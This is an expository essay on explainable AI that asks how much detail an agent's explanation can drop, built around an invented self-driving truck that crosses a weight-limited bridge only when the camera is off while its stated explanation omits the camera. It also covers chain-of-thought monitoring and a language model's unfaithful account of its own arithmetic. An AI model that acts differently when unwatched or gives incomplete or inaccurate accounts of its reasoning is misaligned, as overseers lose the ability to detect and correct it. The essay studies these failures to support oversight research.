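# What is lost when agents explain decisions at a coarser level than they made them

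## A decision and the explanation given for it

An artificial agent is a computer system that makes decisions and acts on them. People who work with such systems often want to know why an agent acted as it did, and the explanation they get is usually much shorter than the process behind the decision. It leaves out some factors, combines others, and sometimes replaces the real reason with a more presentable one. The field of explainable AI studies how to make these systems understandable, and much of its work concerns which details an explanation can safely omit.

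In an invented example, a self-driving delivery truck can reach its customers by crossing a bridge with a weight limit or by taking a long road around it. A camera on the bridge records overweight vehicles, but it is not always on, and the truck's software can detect whether it is. Over 100 trips, the truck encounters four situations ("heavy" means over the limit).

| Load | Bridge camera | Trips | Route taken |
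|---|---|---|---|
| Light | On | 40 | Bridge |
| Light | Off | 40 | Bridge |
| Heavy | On | 18 | Long road |
| Heavy | Off | 2 | Bridge |

When the dispatcher asks how the truck picks its routes, the software replies, "Light loads take the bridge, and heavy loads take the long road because of the weight limit."

That explanation fits most days, but it leaves out the camera. The omission is harmless when the load is light, since the truck crosses the bridge either way. When the load is heavy, the route depends on the camera, and on two trips the truck took an overweight load over the bridge, which the explanation rules out. The stated reason is also faulty. If the weight limit alone kept heavy loads off the bridge, it would do so even when the camera was dark. The dispatcher therefore has the wrong action for two trips and an incomplete reason for the eighteen on which the truck did go round.

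### Agents, plans and policies

*Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, by Baier, Keane and colleagues, is about agents that make a series of related decisions over time while pursuing a goal or trying to keep a cost down. The truck is such an agent because today's route affects when it gets back for the next load. A state is everything about the situation that the agent's decision can depend on. For the truck, that means the load and the camera, which give the four rows of the table. An action is something the agent can do in a state, here taking the bridge or the long road.

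Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, write the effect of actions as a function, δ: A × S → S × ℝ, which takes an action and a state and returns the next state and the cost of reaching it. A plan is a sequence of actions ⟨a₁, a₂, …, aₙ⟩ that leads from the present state to the goal, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its steps. "Load up, drive to the river, cross the bridge, unload" is a plan. A policy, written π, gives an action for every state the agent might be in, so that π(heavy, camera off) = bridge. The table is the truck's whole policy. The truck's explanation also has the form of a policy, but it maps load to route and leaves out the camera.

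What counts as an explanation depends on the question. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people who ask "why?" nearly always have an alternative in mind. They want to know why one thing happened (the fact) rather than another that they expected or would have done themselves (the foil). They often leave the foil unstated, which is a problem because an answer that suits one foil may not suit another. In Miller's example, a woman opens a door because she is hot. This is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave the door shut, but a poor one for someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action.

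The same happens with the truck. Someone who asks why it took the long road rather than the bridge will probably be satisfied with "heavy load". If the dispatcher instead asks why it crossed the bridge today but went round with the same load yesterday, the load can't be the explanation, because only the camera differed between the two days. However, a dispatcher who hasn't heard about either overweight crossing has no reason to ask.

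Miller also distinguishes explanation from justification. A justification gives reasons why a decision is good, but does not necessarily describe how anyone reached it. "Because of the weight limit" is an excellent justification for taking a heavy load round by the road, but a much weaker explanation of what made the truck go that way.

### Three kinds of agent

Quite different software could produce the truck's four choices, and what an explanation has to compress differs with it.

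A planner works from an explicit model of which actions exist, what each one requires and changes, and what it costs. It searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, preferably at low cost. A planning truck's model would include the road map, the weight limit and the fine for a recorded breach. With the camera off, the planner no longer counts the fine, so the bridge becomes the cheaper route. An engineer could find the line in the model responsible for this. But plans can run to hundreds or even thousands of steps, as Baier and colleagues point out, and a reader who could follow any single step may still be unable to understand the whole plan.

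In reinforcement learning, nobody has to write the decision rule. The agent tries actions, in the world or in a simulator, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Suppose the truck earns reward for quick deliveries and loses some for every recorded breach. After enough trips, it could settle on crossing with heavy loads only when the camera is off, although no programmer mentioned the camera. The learned rule, called a policy, is often stored in a neural network, a large array of unlabeled numbers. Engineers can use methods that identify which inputs most influenced a single action. Baier and colleagues note that these methods do not show how the action serves the agent's longer-term aim, which is often what someone asking about a policy wants to know.

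A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes each token through a stack of layers, and the numbers inside those layers are called activations. The model becomes an agent when other software carries out what it writes, such as a command that sets the truck's route. Many recent models also write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act.

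A language model's chain of thought can be part of the reasoning behind a decision as well as a commentary on it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base their argument on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. While a Transformer computes a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To return to an earlier layer, it has to be output as text and fed back in with the next token. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. Short reasoning doesn't have to, because it fits inside the activations. Korbak and colleagues warn that even on hard tasks, the text may contain only the innocent part of the reasoning.

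The reasoning "Heavy load, camera off, take the bridge" is so short that a language model steering the truck could do it without writing anything about the camera. Experimenters have extensively tested how often models leave out such things. Engineers usually have to build a separate program to explain a planner or a learned policy, but a language model can write its own explanation. That explanation is in the same sort of prose as the model's written reasoning, so the two are easy to confuse.

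### Why explanations are coarse

People have limited attention. Miller found that they rarely expect the complete cause of an event and are good at picking one or two causes from a sometimes endless number. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on agents that plan, recommends that machines' explanations likewise contain only the relevant details and, in some sense, as few as possible.

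Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, measured how much shorter an explanation becomes when the question names a specific alternative. BDI (belief, desire, intention) agents choose actions by working through a tree of goals and ways to achieve them. In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card in order to get coffee from the kitchen. The answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six factors, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out of the office and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to the shop's. The answer to "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?" has two factors, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred using that one. Winikoff repeated the comparison on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once the full explanation passed ten factors, the typical answer to the narrower question stayed about the same length however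 long the full one grew.

Winikoff then tested explanations on people and received 104 usable responses. In two of six scenarios, participants who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than those who read none. The scenarios were simple and the other four showed no such difference, so the finding suggests that full explanations can lower confidence but may not generally do so. In a scenario about a robot making pancakes, participants preferred the full explanation to the short one. The software had produced the short one by contrasting using a spatula with tossing the pancake in the air, which left out the fact that the pancake was ready to turn. Winikoff plausibly suggests that participants were not thinking of tossing as the alternative.

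Extra detail can also make errors harder to catch. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) reports experiments with several thousand people, in which those who could see the inner workings of the model they were using were less likely to correct it when it made a sizable mistake. The group that saw the most information did worst on several measures. The researchers found this last pattern only when they went back over finished experiments, so it suggests information overload but doesn't establish it.

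Limited attention is only part of the problem. Chakraborti and colleagues argue that users need explanations because they can compute far less than the planner and have a different picture of the task. Without those two differences, there would be nothing to explain. A dispatcher, for example, may not know that the bridge has a camera. The words "camera off" would then explain little until someone added what the camera records and the consequences of a recorded breach, which would triple the length of the explanation.

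Sometimes the user has no word for what the agent based its decision on. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, call this a "vocabulary mismatch" and try to answer in the user's own terms. For the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a user supplies concepts such as "skull on the left", and the researchers train a small classifier to detect each concept in the agent's internal states. If the user asks why the agent didn't walk left, the system samples situations in which walking left works, finds that none of them has a skull on the left, and gives the absence of a skull as the missing condition. When none of the user's concepts fits, the system usefully signals that the list is incomplete.

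Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think the shortage of words is more fundamental. They point to the 37th move in the second game that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and any general pattern behind it still has no name. A complete record of a network's computation would be exact, but most readers would not understand it. A broad statement about a chess program, such as their example "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage", is easy to read but too vague to rely on. They see no single right level of detail between these two, and they propose coining new words. They recount a study in which four top chess grandmasters learned concepts that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero, which gives some reason for optimism.

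Some loss of detail is unavoidable, but the explanation in the truck example could have included "when the camera is on." The phrase is only five words long. Dispatchers know what a camera is, and one who hadn't heard of this camera could learn about it in a sentence.

### Who is asking

How much detail an explanation needs depends on who wants it. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) lists the usual groups. Developers want to debug the system, and people who use it to make decisions want to know how far to trust it. People affected by a decision may want to contest it, while regulators audit for compliance with the law. One explanation will not suit all these groups. For example, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that the formal documentation auditors require can conflict with the simplicity users want.

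A customer waiting for a late parcel needs to know only that heavy loads take the longer route. The engineer needs to know every input that can change the route. The bridge's owner, who bears the damage, needs to know that an overweight truck crossed and why. The overseer is the person or system responsible for noticing when an agent does something it should not. To the overseer, the two heavy crossings matter more than the other 98 trips combined. Because they are the rarest case in the table, they are also the most likely to be left out of a summary written for the customer.

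The EU's AI Act has separate provisions for people affected by AI-based decisions and for people who oversee the systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 86* text, people significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This standard allows some coarseness. The European Commission's *Article 14* text is more demanding. It requires providers to build high-risk systems so that human overseers can detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. The right to an explanation took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The date for the oversight rule is 2 December 2027 for the same list of systems, according to the same site's *Article 14*.

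An overseer of thousands of agents cannot read everything they produce, and so relies on a monitor, a program that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and flags what looks wrong. The monitor is often another language model. If it reads the chain of thought, developers can block a flagged action, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely, as Korbak and colleagues describe. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways monitoring can fail: the text lacks the relevant information, the information is there but hard to understand, or the monitor misjudges what is clearly there. A monitor that could read only the truck's one-sentence explanation would face the first problem, however capable it was.

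How much of what drove a decision can an explanation leave out before it misleads the person relying on it? If that person is an overseer, can the missing part hide unsafe reasoning, or can the overseer reliably check the explanation against the finer level at which the agent decided?

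## What makes one description coarser than another, and how to measure the loss

A short explanation loses information because it treats different situations as the same. This is called abstraction, a mapping that merges several detailed states, steps or causes into one coarser one. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, write a state abstraction as a function φ: S → S̄ that assigns each detailed state in S to a coarse state in S̄. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly for reward.) Several detailed states can share one coarse state, so you can't recover the detailed state from the coarse one, just as you can't tell from "heavy load" alone whether the bridge camera was on.

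### Merging states and steps

The truck's explanation drops the camera variable. It is the function φ(load, camera) = load, which maps four states to two. A more selective description could merge the two light-load states but keep the two heavy-load states separate. This leaves three states and drops the camera only where it doesn't affect the route.

One description is coarser than another if it merges every pair of states that the other merges, and at least one more pair. The load-only description is therefore coarser than the three-state one. Descriptions by load and by camera are not comparable, because each keeps a distinction that the other loses. Researchers who explain plans arrange such descriptions in a lattice from fine to coarse. Policy graphs summarize a learned policy by showing merged states and the moves between them.

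An agent's steps can also be merged. The usual unit in reinforcement learning is the option, which consists of a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. "Drive to the river" is an option that covers hundreds of small steering and braking actions. Suppose the truck's software checks the camera's status as the truck approaches the bridge. If a trip log listed "drive to the river, cross the bridge, unload", every entry would be accurate, but the log would leave out that check.

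Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, similarly merge the events in an agent's log. At the level for programmers, the log records each perception, belief update, plan selection and change to a goal. Mapping functions turn these entries into coarser events about beliefs, goals and intentions for the agent's designers. The paper leaves a still coarser level, for end users, to future work. The reason given for an event also depends on the level. The programmers' version links an event to the nearest goal, while the designers' version links it to the closest event that caused it.

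### Merging causes

A causal description should also give the right answer when someone changes something. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) defines a causal model as a set of variables with equations that fix each variable's value from the others. An intervention sets some variables by force and lets the rest follow. One of the paper's examples is an election with 99 voters and two possible advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and everyone within a group responds to the advertisements in the same way. A coarser model can therefore replace the 99 votes with three group totals, and the final count with the winning side.

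The coarse model is acceptable if two routes lead to the same place. One can intervene in the detailed model and then translate the result, or translate the intervention first and carry it out in the coarse model. In symbols:

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

Here M_L(u, i) is what happens in the detailed (low-level) model in background circumstances u under intervention i, and M_H is the coarse (high-level) model. The function τ translates outcomes, τ_U translates circumstances and ω translates interventions. The equation has to hold for every intervention the coarse model is meant to cover. Making voter 3 vote yes is not one of these interventions, because it has no counterpart in a model that contains only group totals. Beckers and Halpern also warn against replacing three variables with their sum if two settings with the same sum can lead to different outcomes.

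The truck's explanation breaks that rule. Setting the load to "heavy" gives the long road in the coarse model, but in the detailed model the result also depends on the camera. A different two-way split works if it combines load and camera into a single variable, whether a crossing would be recorded as a breach. The truck takes the long road if it would be and the bridge if not. This model also has only two cases, and it gives the right route whenever someone sets load and camera together.

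*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of merging as "lossy" but still accurate, and breaks it down into three operations: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. The "on record" model merges load and camera into one variable with four values, then merges three of those values into "no". The original explanation drops a variable that mattered.

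### When merging costs nothing

In reinforcement learning, people merge states mainly to save computation, so they ask whether an agent that sees only the coarse states can still act as well as before. Li, Walsh and Littman's *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (2006) brought the various merging rules into one framework. Several of these rules use the action value Q(s, a), which is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on.

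To apply the rules to the truck, suppose a delivery by the bridge earns a reward of 1 and a delivery by the long road earns 0.7. A heavy load lowers the reward by 0.05 on either route because the truck is slower, and a recorded breach lowers it by another 0.8. Suppose also the next load and the next camera setting don't depend on today's trip. The truck's policy is then the best available. A heavy load earns 0.65 by the long road, 0.15 over the bridge with the camera on, and 0.95 over the bridge with the camera off.

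| Merge two states if they have the same... | Does planning with the merged states always find a best policy? | Coarse states for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics and rewards | Yes | 3 |
| Value for every action | Yes | 3 |
| Best action, with the same value | Yes | 3 |
| Best action | No | 2 |

"Same dynamics and rewards" means each action gives the same reward in both states and leads to each coarse state with the same probability. The answers in the middle column come from the summary by Walsh and colleagues.

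In the last row, an agent that already knows the best action in every state can group states by that action and lose nothing, since it will still act the same way. But a planner that has to work out what to do from the merged states alone can go wrong. Two states may call for the same action even though one has much better prospects. The merged model averages them, so the planner may misjudge whether either is worth reaching. Walsh and colleagues show this in a small grid world with four state variables. Merging by action values kept three of the variables, merging by best action and its value kept two, and merging by best action alone kept one. Planning with that one variable produced a worse policy.

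Exact matches are rare outside small examples. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore ask how much an agent can lose when the merged states have only roughly equal action values. They prove that, for every state s,

V*(s) − V^φ(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

V*(s) is the total reward an agent can expect from state s under the best policy. V^φ(s) is the total it can expect if it plans with the merged states and then applies that plan in the detailed ones. ε is the most that an action's value can differ between two merged states. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much. All rewards lie between 0 and 1.

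The proof has three steps. First, merging changes the value of any action by at most ε/(1 − γ), because an error of up to ε can recur at every future step and the discounted sum 1 + γ + γ² + ... equals 1/(1 − γ). Second, the planner may overrate one action and underrate another by that amount, so its choice can be worse than the best one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). Third, the planner can make such a mistake at every step, which multiplies the bound by another 1/(1 − γ) and gives 2ε/(1 − γ)².

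If ε is zero, the bound is zero and the merging is lossless. No policy's total reward can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is uninformative when ε is at least (1 − γ)/2, where it reaches or passes that maximum. Merging the truck's unrecorded heavy crossings with its light ones requires an ε of 0.05. With γ = 0.5, the bound on the loss is 0.4 out of a possible 2. With γ = 0.9, it is 10, the maximum possible loss. The actual loss is zero in both cases, since the truck should take the bridge in all the merged states. The bound is a worst-case guarantee and is fairly loose for agents that look far ahead.

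### Good for acting, bad for explaining

An abstraction that is good for acting can be bad for explaining. Merging by best action sorts the truck's states into "bridge" (light load with the camera on, light load with it off, heavy load with it off) and "long road" (heavy load with the camera on). This reproduces all 100 trips. But it groups 80 lawful crossings with two overweight ones, even though the truck crosses with a light load because the bridge can carry it and with a heavy load because nobody is recording. An explanation built on these groups would be circular, because the groups are defined by the route the truck takes.

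The grouping is the same as in the causal model with the "on record" variable. That model is more informative only because its variable's name refers to the recording. Even in that model, the value "no" covers both a lawful crossing and an unlawful one that the camera missed, and the bridge's owner would want to tell them apart.

The stricter rules don't reliably help either. They kept the heavy, unrecorded crossings separate only because a heavy truck is slower. Without that 0.05, all four rules in the table merge those crossings with the light ones, even the rule that requires identical dynamics and rewards, because the truck's rewards don't include damage to the bridge. "Lossless" in this literature means that the agent loses no reward. An overseer may still lose something, most likely where the reward leaves out something the overseer cares about.

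### Three measurements of the truck's explanation

The most common score for an explanation is its fidelity, which is how often it correctly predicts the agent's action. "Light loads take the bridge, and heavy loads take the long road" is right on 40 + 40 + 18 = 98 trips out of 100, but on the two trips it gets wrong, the truck broke the weight limit. Fidelity counts every trip equally, so a rare kind of error barely affects the score, however serious it is. Fidelity also needs a baseline, because "The truck always takes the bridge" explains nothing and is still right on 82 trips.

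A tester can instead change an input and check whether the explanation still holds. Here the tester flips the camera on every trip and leaves the load unchanged.

| Load | Camera after the flip | Trips | Actual route | Predicted route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Off | 40 | Bridge | Bridge |
| Light | On | 40 | Bridge | Bridge |
| Heavy | Off | 18 | Bridge | Long road |
| Heavy | On | 2 | Long road | Long road |

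The explanation is now right on 40 + 40 + 2 = 82 trips, down from 98, which shows that something outside the explanation affects the route. But the tester had to suspect the camera to find this out. The score also depends on how the tester changes the camera. After the flip, "always the bridge" is right on 98 trips, more than the real explanation. If the tester instead sets the camera by tossing a coin before each trip, both are right on 90 trips on average.

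Information theory gives a measure of completeness, or how much of what produced the decision the explanation covers. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The truck takes the bridge on 82 percent of trips and the long road on 18 percent, so someone who knows nothing else about a trip faces an uncertainty of

−0.82 × log₂ 0.82 − 0.18 × log₂ 0.18 ≈ 0.235 + 0.445 = 0.680 bits

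Once that person knows the load, the 80 light trips hold no uncertainty at all. Of the 20 heavy ones, 90 percent take the long road and 10 percent the bridge, which leaves

0.20 × (−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.20 × 0.469 ≈ 0.094 bits

The load therefore accounts for 1 − 0.094/0.680, or about 86 percent, of the uncertainty about the route. Researchers also apply such information measures to chains of thought.

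The 86 percent measures how informative the load is, not whether the explanation uses it correctly. "Heavy loads take the bridge, and light loads take the long road" would also get 86 percent, although it is wrong on 98 trips. The figure also depends on which trips took place. If the camera had been on for all 20 heavy trips, the load would have accounted for 100 percent of the uncertainty and fidelity would have been perfect, but the truck would still have broken the limit with the camera off. Flipping the camera would have revealed this, with a score of 80.

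None of the three measurements assesses the stated reason, "because of the weight limit." An explanation that gave the steepness of the bridge as the reason would get the same scores. The grouping by best action also scores 100 percent on all three, even though it is uninformative.

### Swapping values inside a network

Changing the camera tests how the truck responds to its inputs. With a neural network, experimenters can also change the activations to test whether the network reaches its decisions the way an explanation describes. Their main tool is the interchange intervention, in which they run the network on two inputs, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and let the computation finish.

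*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the result at some location, and then adds the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. The experimenter then runs it on 4, 5 and 6 and copies the value at that location into the first run. If the hypothesis is right, the copied value is 4 + 5 = 9, and the first run should output 9 + 3 = 12. If the network's outputs match the hypothesis's predictions for every pair of inputs, and the location of the third number passes the same test, the simple procedure is a causal abstraction of the network.

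The share of swaps on which they agree is called interchange intervention accuracy. Ordinary accuracy can't replace it, because a network can get every ordinary input right and still fail some of the swaps. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes one such network.

Suppose a neural network steers the truck and one of its internal values stores the load. The explanation implies that copying this value from one run into another should always produce the route for the first run's load. The four states give 16 ordered pairs of runs. The explanation fails whenever a "heavy" value is copied into a run with the camera off, because the truck then takes the bridge. This happens in 4 of the 16 pairs, so the interchange accuracy is 75 percent.

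*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats success on such swaps as a weaker relation than full causal abstraction, because the experimenter can copy in only values that the network produces on some input. Agreement under interventions also doesn't show where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes. The experimenter has to find the place, and a concept such as "heavy" is often spread over many neurons. The usual solution is an alignment map, a reversible transformation that rewrites the activations in new coordinates, so that one coordinate may stand for the load. The experimenter swaps that coordinate and then transforms the activations back. To find the map, the experimenter trains it until the swaps give the results that the hypothesis predicts.

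Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) object to this training in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove that if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The other assumptions are mild: there are no more possible inputs than whole numbers, each layer preserves all the information about the input, each layer can give rise to every output, and the network is big enough to match the order of the algorithm's steps. If a layer preserves the whole input, a sufficiently flexible map can recover that input, compute what the algorithm would do, and set the activations to whatever makes the network do the same. The experimenter then credits the network with a computation that the map performs.

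Sutter and colleagues tested language models with random, untrained weights on working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The models could not do the task, yet the flexible maps reached 100 percent interchange accuracy. Linear maps tracked the models' real ability much more closely. The flexible maps also did badly on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, so testing on new material catches at least some of these false matches.

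In the truck example, the theorem cannot justify an explanation that gets an ordinary trip wrong, so the two overweight crossings are enough to show that the load-only account is wrong. But if the test set contained no trips with a heavy load and the camera off, a flexible map could give that account a perfect score.

One reply is to allow only linear maps, but these can mislead too. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for the restriction, reporting that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable in a non-linear way. However, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that if one direction in the activations reflects some property of the input and another influences the output, a linear map can connect the two even if the network never does.

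Sutter and colleagues tested the hypothesis that Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, keeps track of whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. Using a linear map only slightly more flexible than the rotations in the standard method, they found a feature that behaved as predicted. For example, a successful swap switches off the carry in 27 + 64 and changes the answer from 91 to 81. They then deleted the part of the activations that contained the feature. Accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while deleting random parts of the same size left it at about 99.1. Models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the feature. It is still strong evidence that the model was adding in some other way, even though the swaps had come out as the hypothesis predicted.

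## When leaving detail out misleads and when it helps

A fidelity score can show that an explanation is faulty, but not identify the fault. The explanation may omit a factor that affected the decision, use one word for factors that work differently, or state something false, and each of these faults needs its own test.

### Omitting, merging and misstating

In *Explanatory autonomy* (2018), the philosopher James Woodward distinguishes two ways a causal explanation can be deficient. It can falsely claim that an outcome depends on something, or it can omit something the outcome does depend on. Omission, unlike falsity, comes in degrees. Merging doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a vague word may be accurate in one sense and wrong in another.

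All these faults show up when someone changes a factor and compares the result with what the explanation implies.

| Fault | Explanation | Change | Implied result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Heavy loads take the long road." | With a heavy load, switch the camera off | Still the long road | Bridge |
| Merging | "The truck avoids the bridge when the risk is high." | With the camera off, replace a light load with a heavy one | Long road | Bridge |
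| False statement | "Heavy loads avoid the bridge because it is steep." | With a heavy load and the camera on, make the bridge level | Bridge | Still the long road |

To look for an omission, a tester changes something the explanation doesn't mention and keeps everything it does mention the same, and the decision should not change. To check a merged term, the tester changes the factors it covers one at a time, and each should affect the decision in the same way. "Risk" fails because it covers both damage to the bridge and a fine for the company, and only the fine affects the route. To check a stated reason, the tester changes the factor it names, and the decision should change accordingly, which it doesn't when that factor is steepness.

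"Because of the weight limit" passes the test because, with the camera on, raising the limit above the truck's weight would send the truck over the bridge. The main fault in the software's reply is that it omits the camera. Adding "usually" would make the reply true but still incomplete.

The test can miss a cause when a backup cause would have produced the same result. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, discusses a measure that needs only one vote to pass and gets two. Changing either vote alone makes no difference, so the test would wrongly reject the claim that the first person's vote helped to pass the measure. The tester has to remove the second vote and then change the first. If an agent has many overlapping reasons for an action, finding the right combination could take many trials.

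### Soundness and completeness

Research on how people use explanations has a similar pair of terms, soundness and completeness, which Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) took from logic in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it describes all of the system ("the whole truth"). Showing only some of a system's rules reduces completeness, while presenting simpler rules than the system uses reduces soundness. The truck's explanation does both, since it gives a rule with one input when the software uses two.

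Kulesza and colleagues built a music recommender to find out whether soundness or completeness matters more to users. For each participant, it found the 15 most similar listeners among about 200,000 Last.fm users and picked artists they played. It then chose songs by a vote of 100 decision trees, each a series of questions about features such as tempo and loudness. The 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, each received one of four versions of the explanations. To lower soundness, the researchers described a single tree that imitated the 100, or one that used only a single feature. To lower completeness, they showed fewer of the 15 listeners and left out information such as a flow chart of the whole process.

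After each song, participants said why they thought the system had chosen it. The researchers scored each participant by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones, counting answers to a final questionnaire as well. Three of the top four scores came from the group with the soundest and most complete explanations. The researchers had expected moderately sound and complete explanations to work best, but most people who received them scored near the bottom. People whose explanations were sound but incomplete, showing all the complexity of the song selection but little about the rest of the system, formed some of the worst pictures of how it worked.

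Each group had only four or five people, so these results are no more than suggestive. The scoring may also have favored complete explanations, because people who read more had more correct things to repeat.

The participants could not tell inaccurate explanations from incomplete ones. They rated the accuracy and completeness of their explanations on 21-point scales, and the two ratings differed by only 1.5 points on average. Even the group with complete but inaccurate explanations rated them as slightly more accurate than complete. Every participant also assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although they all had a full list of its inputs.

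Kulesza and colleagues suggest that if users find full explanations too much work, designers should give up some soundness and keep completeness. This may be reasonable for a music player, where a wrong idea about loudness does the listener very little harm. It seems like bad advice for an overseer, who may spend time checking a factor that played no part in the decision.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

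If users can't tell what is wrong with an explanation, their approval is weak evidence that it is right. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) therefore separates plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the system's reasoning. For example, a program might learn to explain a model's decisions by imitating explanations that people have written. The program's explanations will probably be plausible, but nothing in its training makes them faithful.

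They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. A judge might see a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation, and rely on that explanation in a legal decision. An obviously bad explanation would do less harm, because the judge would ignore it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that an explanation can help users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, but the highlights would not show which words the system relied on. They therefore recommend keeping human judgments of quality out of tests of faithfulness. One alternative they describe is to delete the words an explanation marks as most important and check that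 the output changes, then delete the least important and check that it doesn't.

They don't expect any explanation to pass every such test, because an explanation approximates the system's reasoning, loses information, and so will differ from it on some inputs. They would prefer to measure faithfulness by degree, for particular tasks or kinds of input. This works well for the truck. "Light loads take the bridge" is faithful for the 80 light trips, whatever the camera is doing, and the trouble is confined to the 20 heavy ones.

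However, losing information does not necessarily make an explanation unfaithful. The "on record" model of the truck loses information about both load and camera but never gives the wrong route. Whether a loss matters depends on what the explanation is supposed to describe.

### The right sum by a different method

An explanation can correctly describe what a system computes but be wrong about how it does so. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the network. The substitute was built from features, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept. They traced how the features influenced one another, then checked some of the results by changing features in the original model.

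When the model added 36 and 59, it worked along two paths at once. One path estimated the size of the answer, combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". The other handled only the last digits, using a memorized table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model answered 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. The tracing showed the same two paths as before and no sign of this procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learned to add through a separate process.

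The reply is fine as a description of the function, since carrying gives the correct sum for any two numbers. It is partly true as a description of the method, because the model combined the 6 and the 9 but did not carry anything. In Miller's terms, the reply is a good justification of 95 but a poor explanation of how the model reached it.

No test that checks only answers can expose the error. Jacovi and Goldberg note that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. They don't endorse the assumption, and addition is a clear counterexample, because different methods of adding give the same sums.

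The tester has to change something inside the network. Lindsey and colleagues did this in a different setting, with the model completing the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal. The model had to add 36 to 1959 to get 1995, which needed the same last-digit table. When they replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the answer changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the table, but it can't rule out carrying, because both sums carry a one.

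Swapping in a pair of digits that doesn't produce a carry would help distinguish the two accounts. Suppose the experimenter replaces "6 plus 9" with "1 plus 2" while the model adds 36 and 59. If the model carries, the last digit becomes 3 and no 1 is carried to the tens, so the answer should be 83. If it estimates the total separately, the answer should be the number near 92 that ends in 3, which is 93.

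The evidence comes from one model, studied through an imperfect substitute network, and the researchers say their tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, the model's false reply can't be excused as a simplification, because "I estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately" would have been both true and shorter.

### The stockings on the right

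People also give wrong accounts of their own decisions. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked passersby in shops to judge the quality of clothing. In one study, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly all denied it had played any part.

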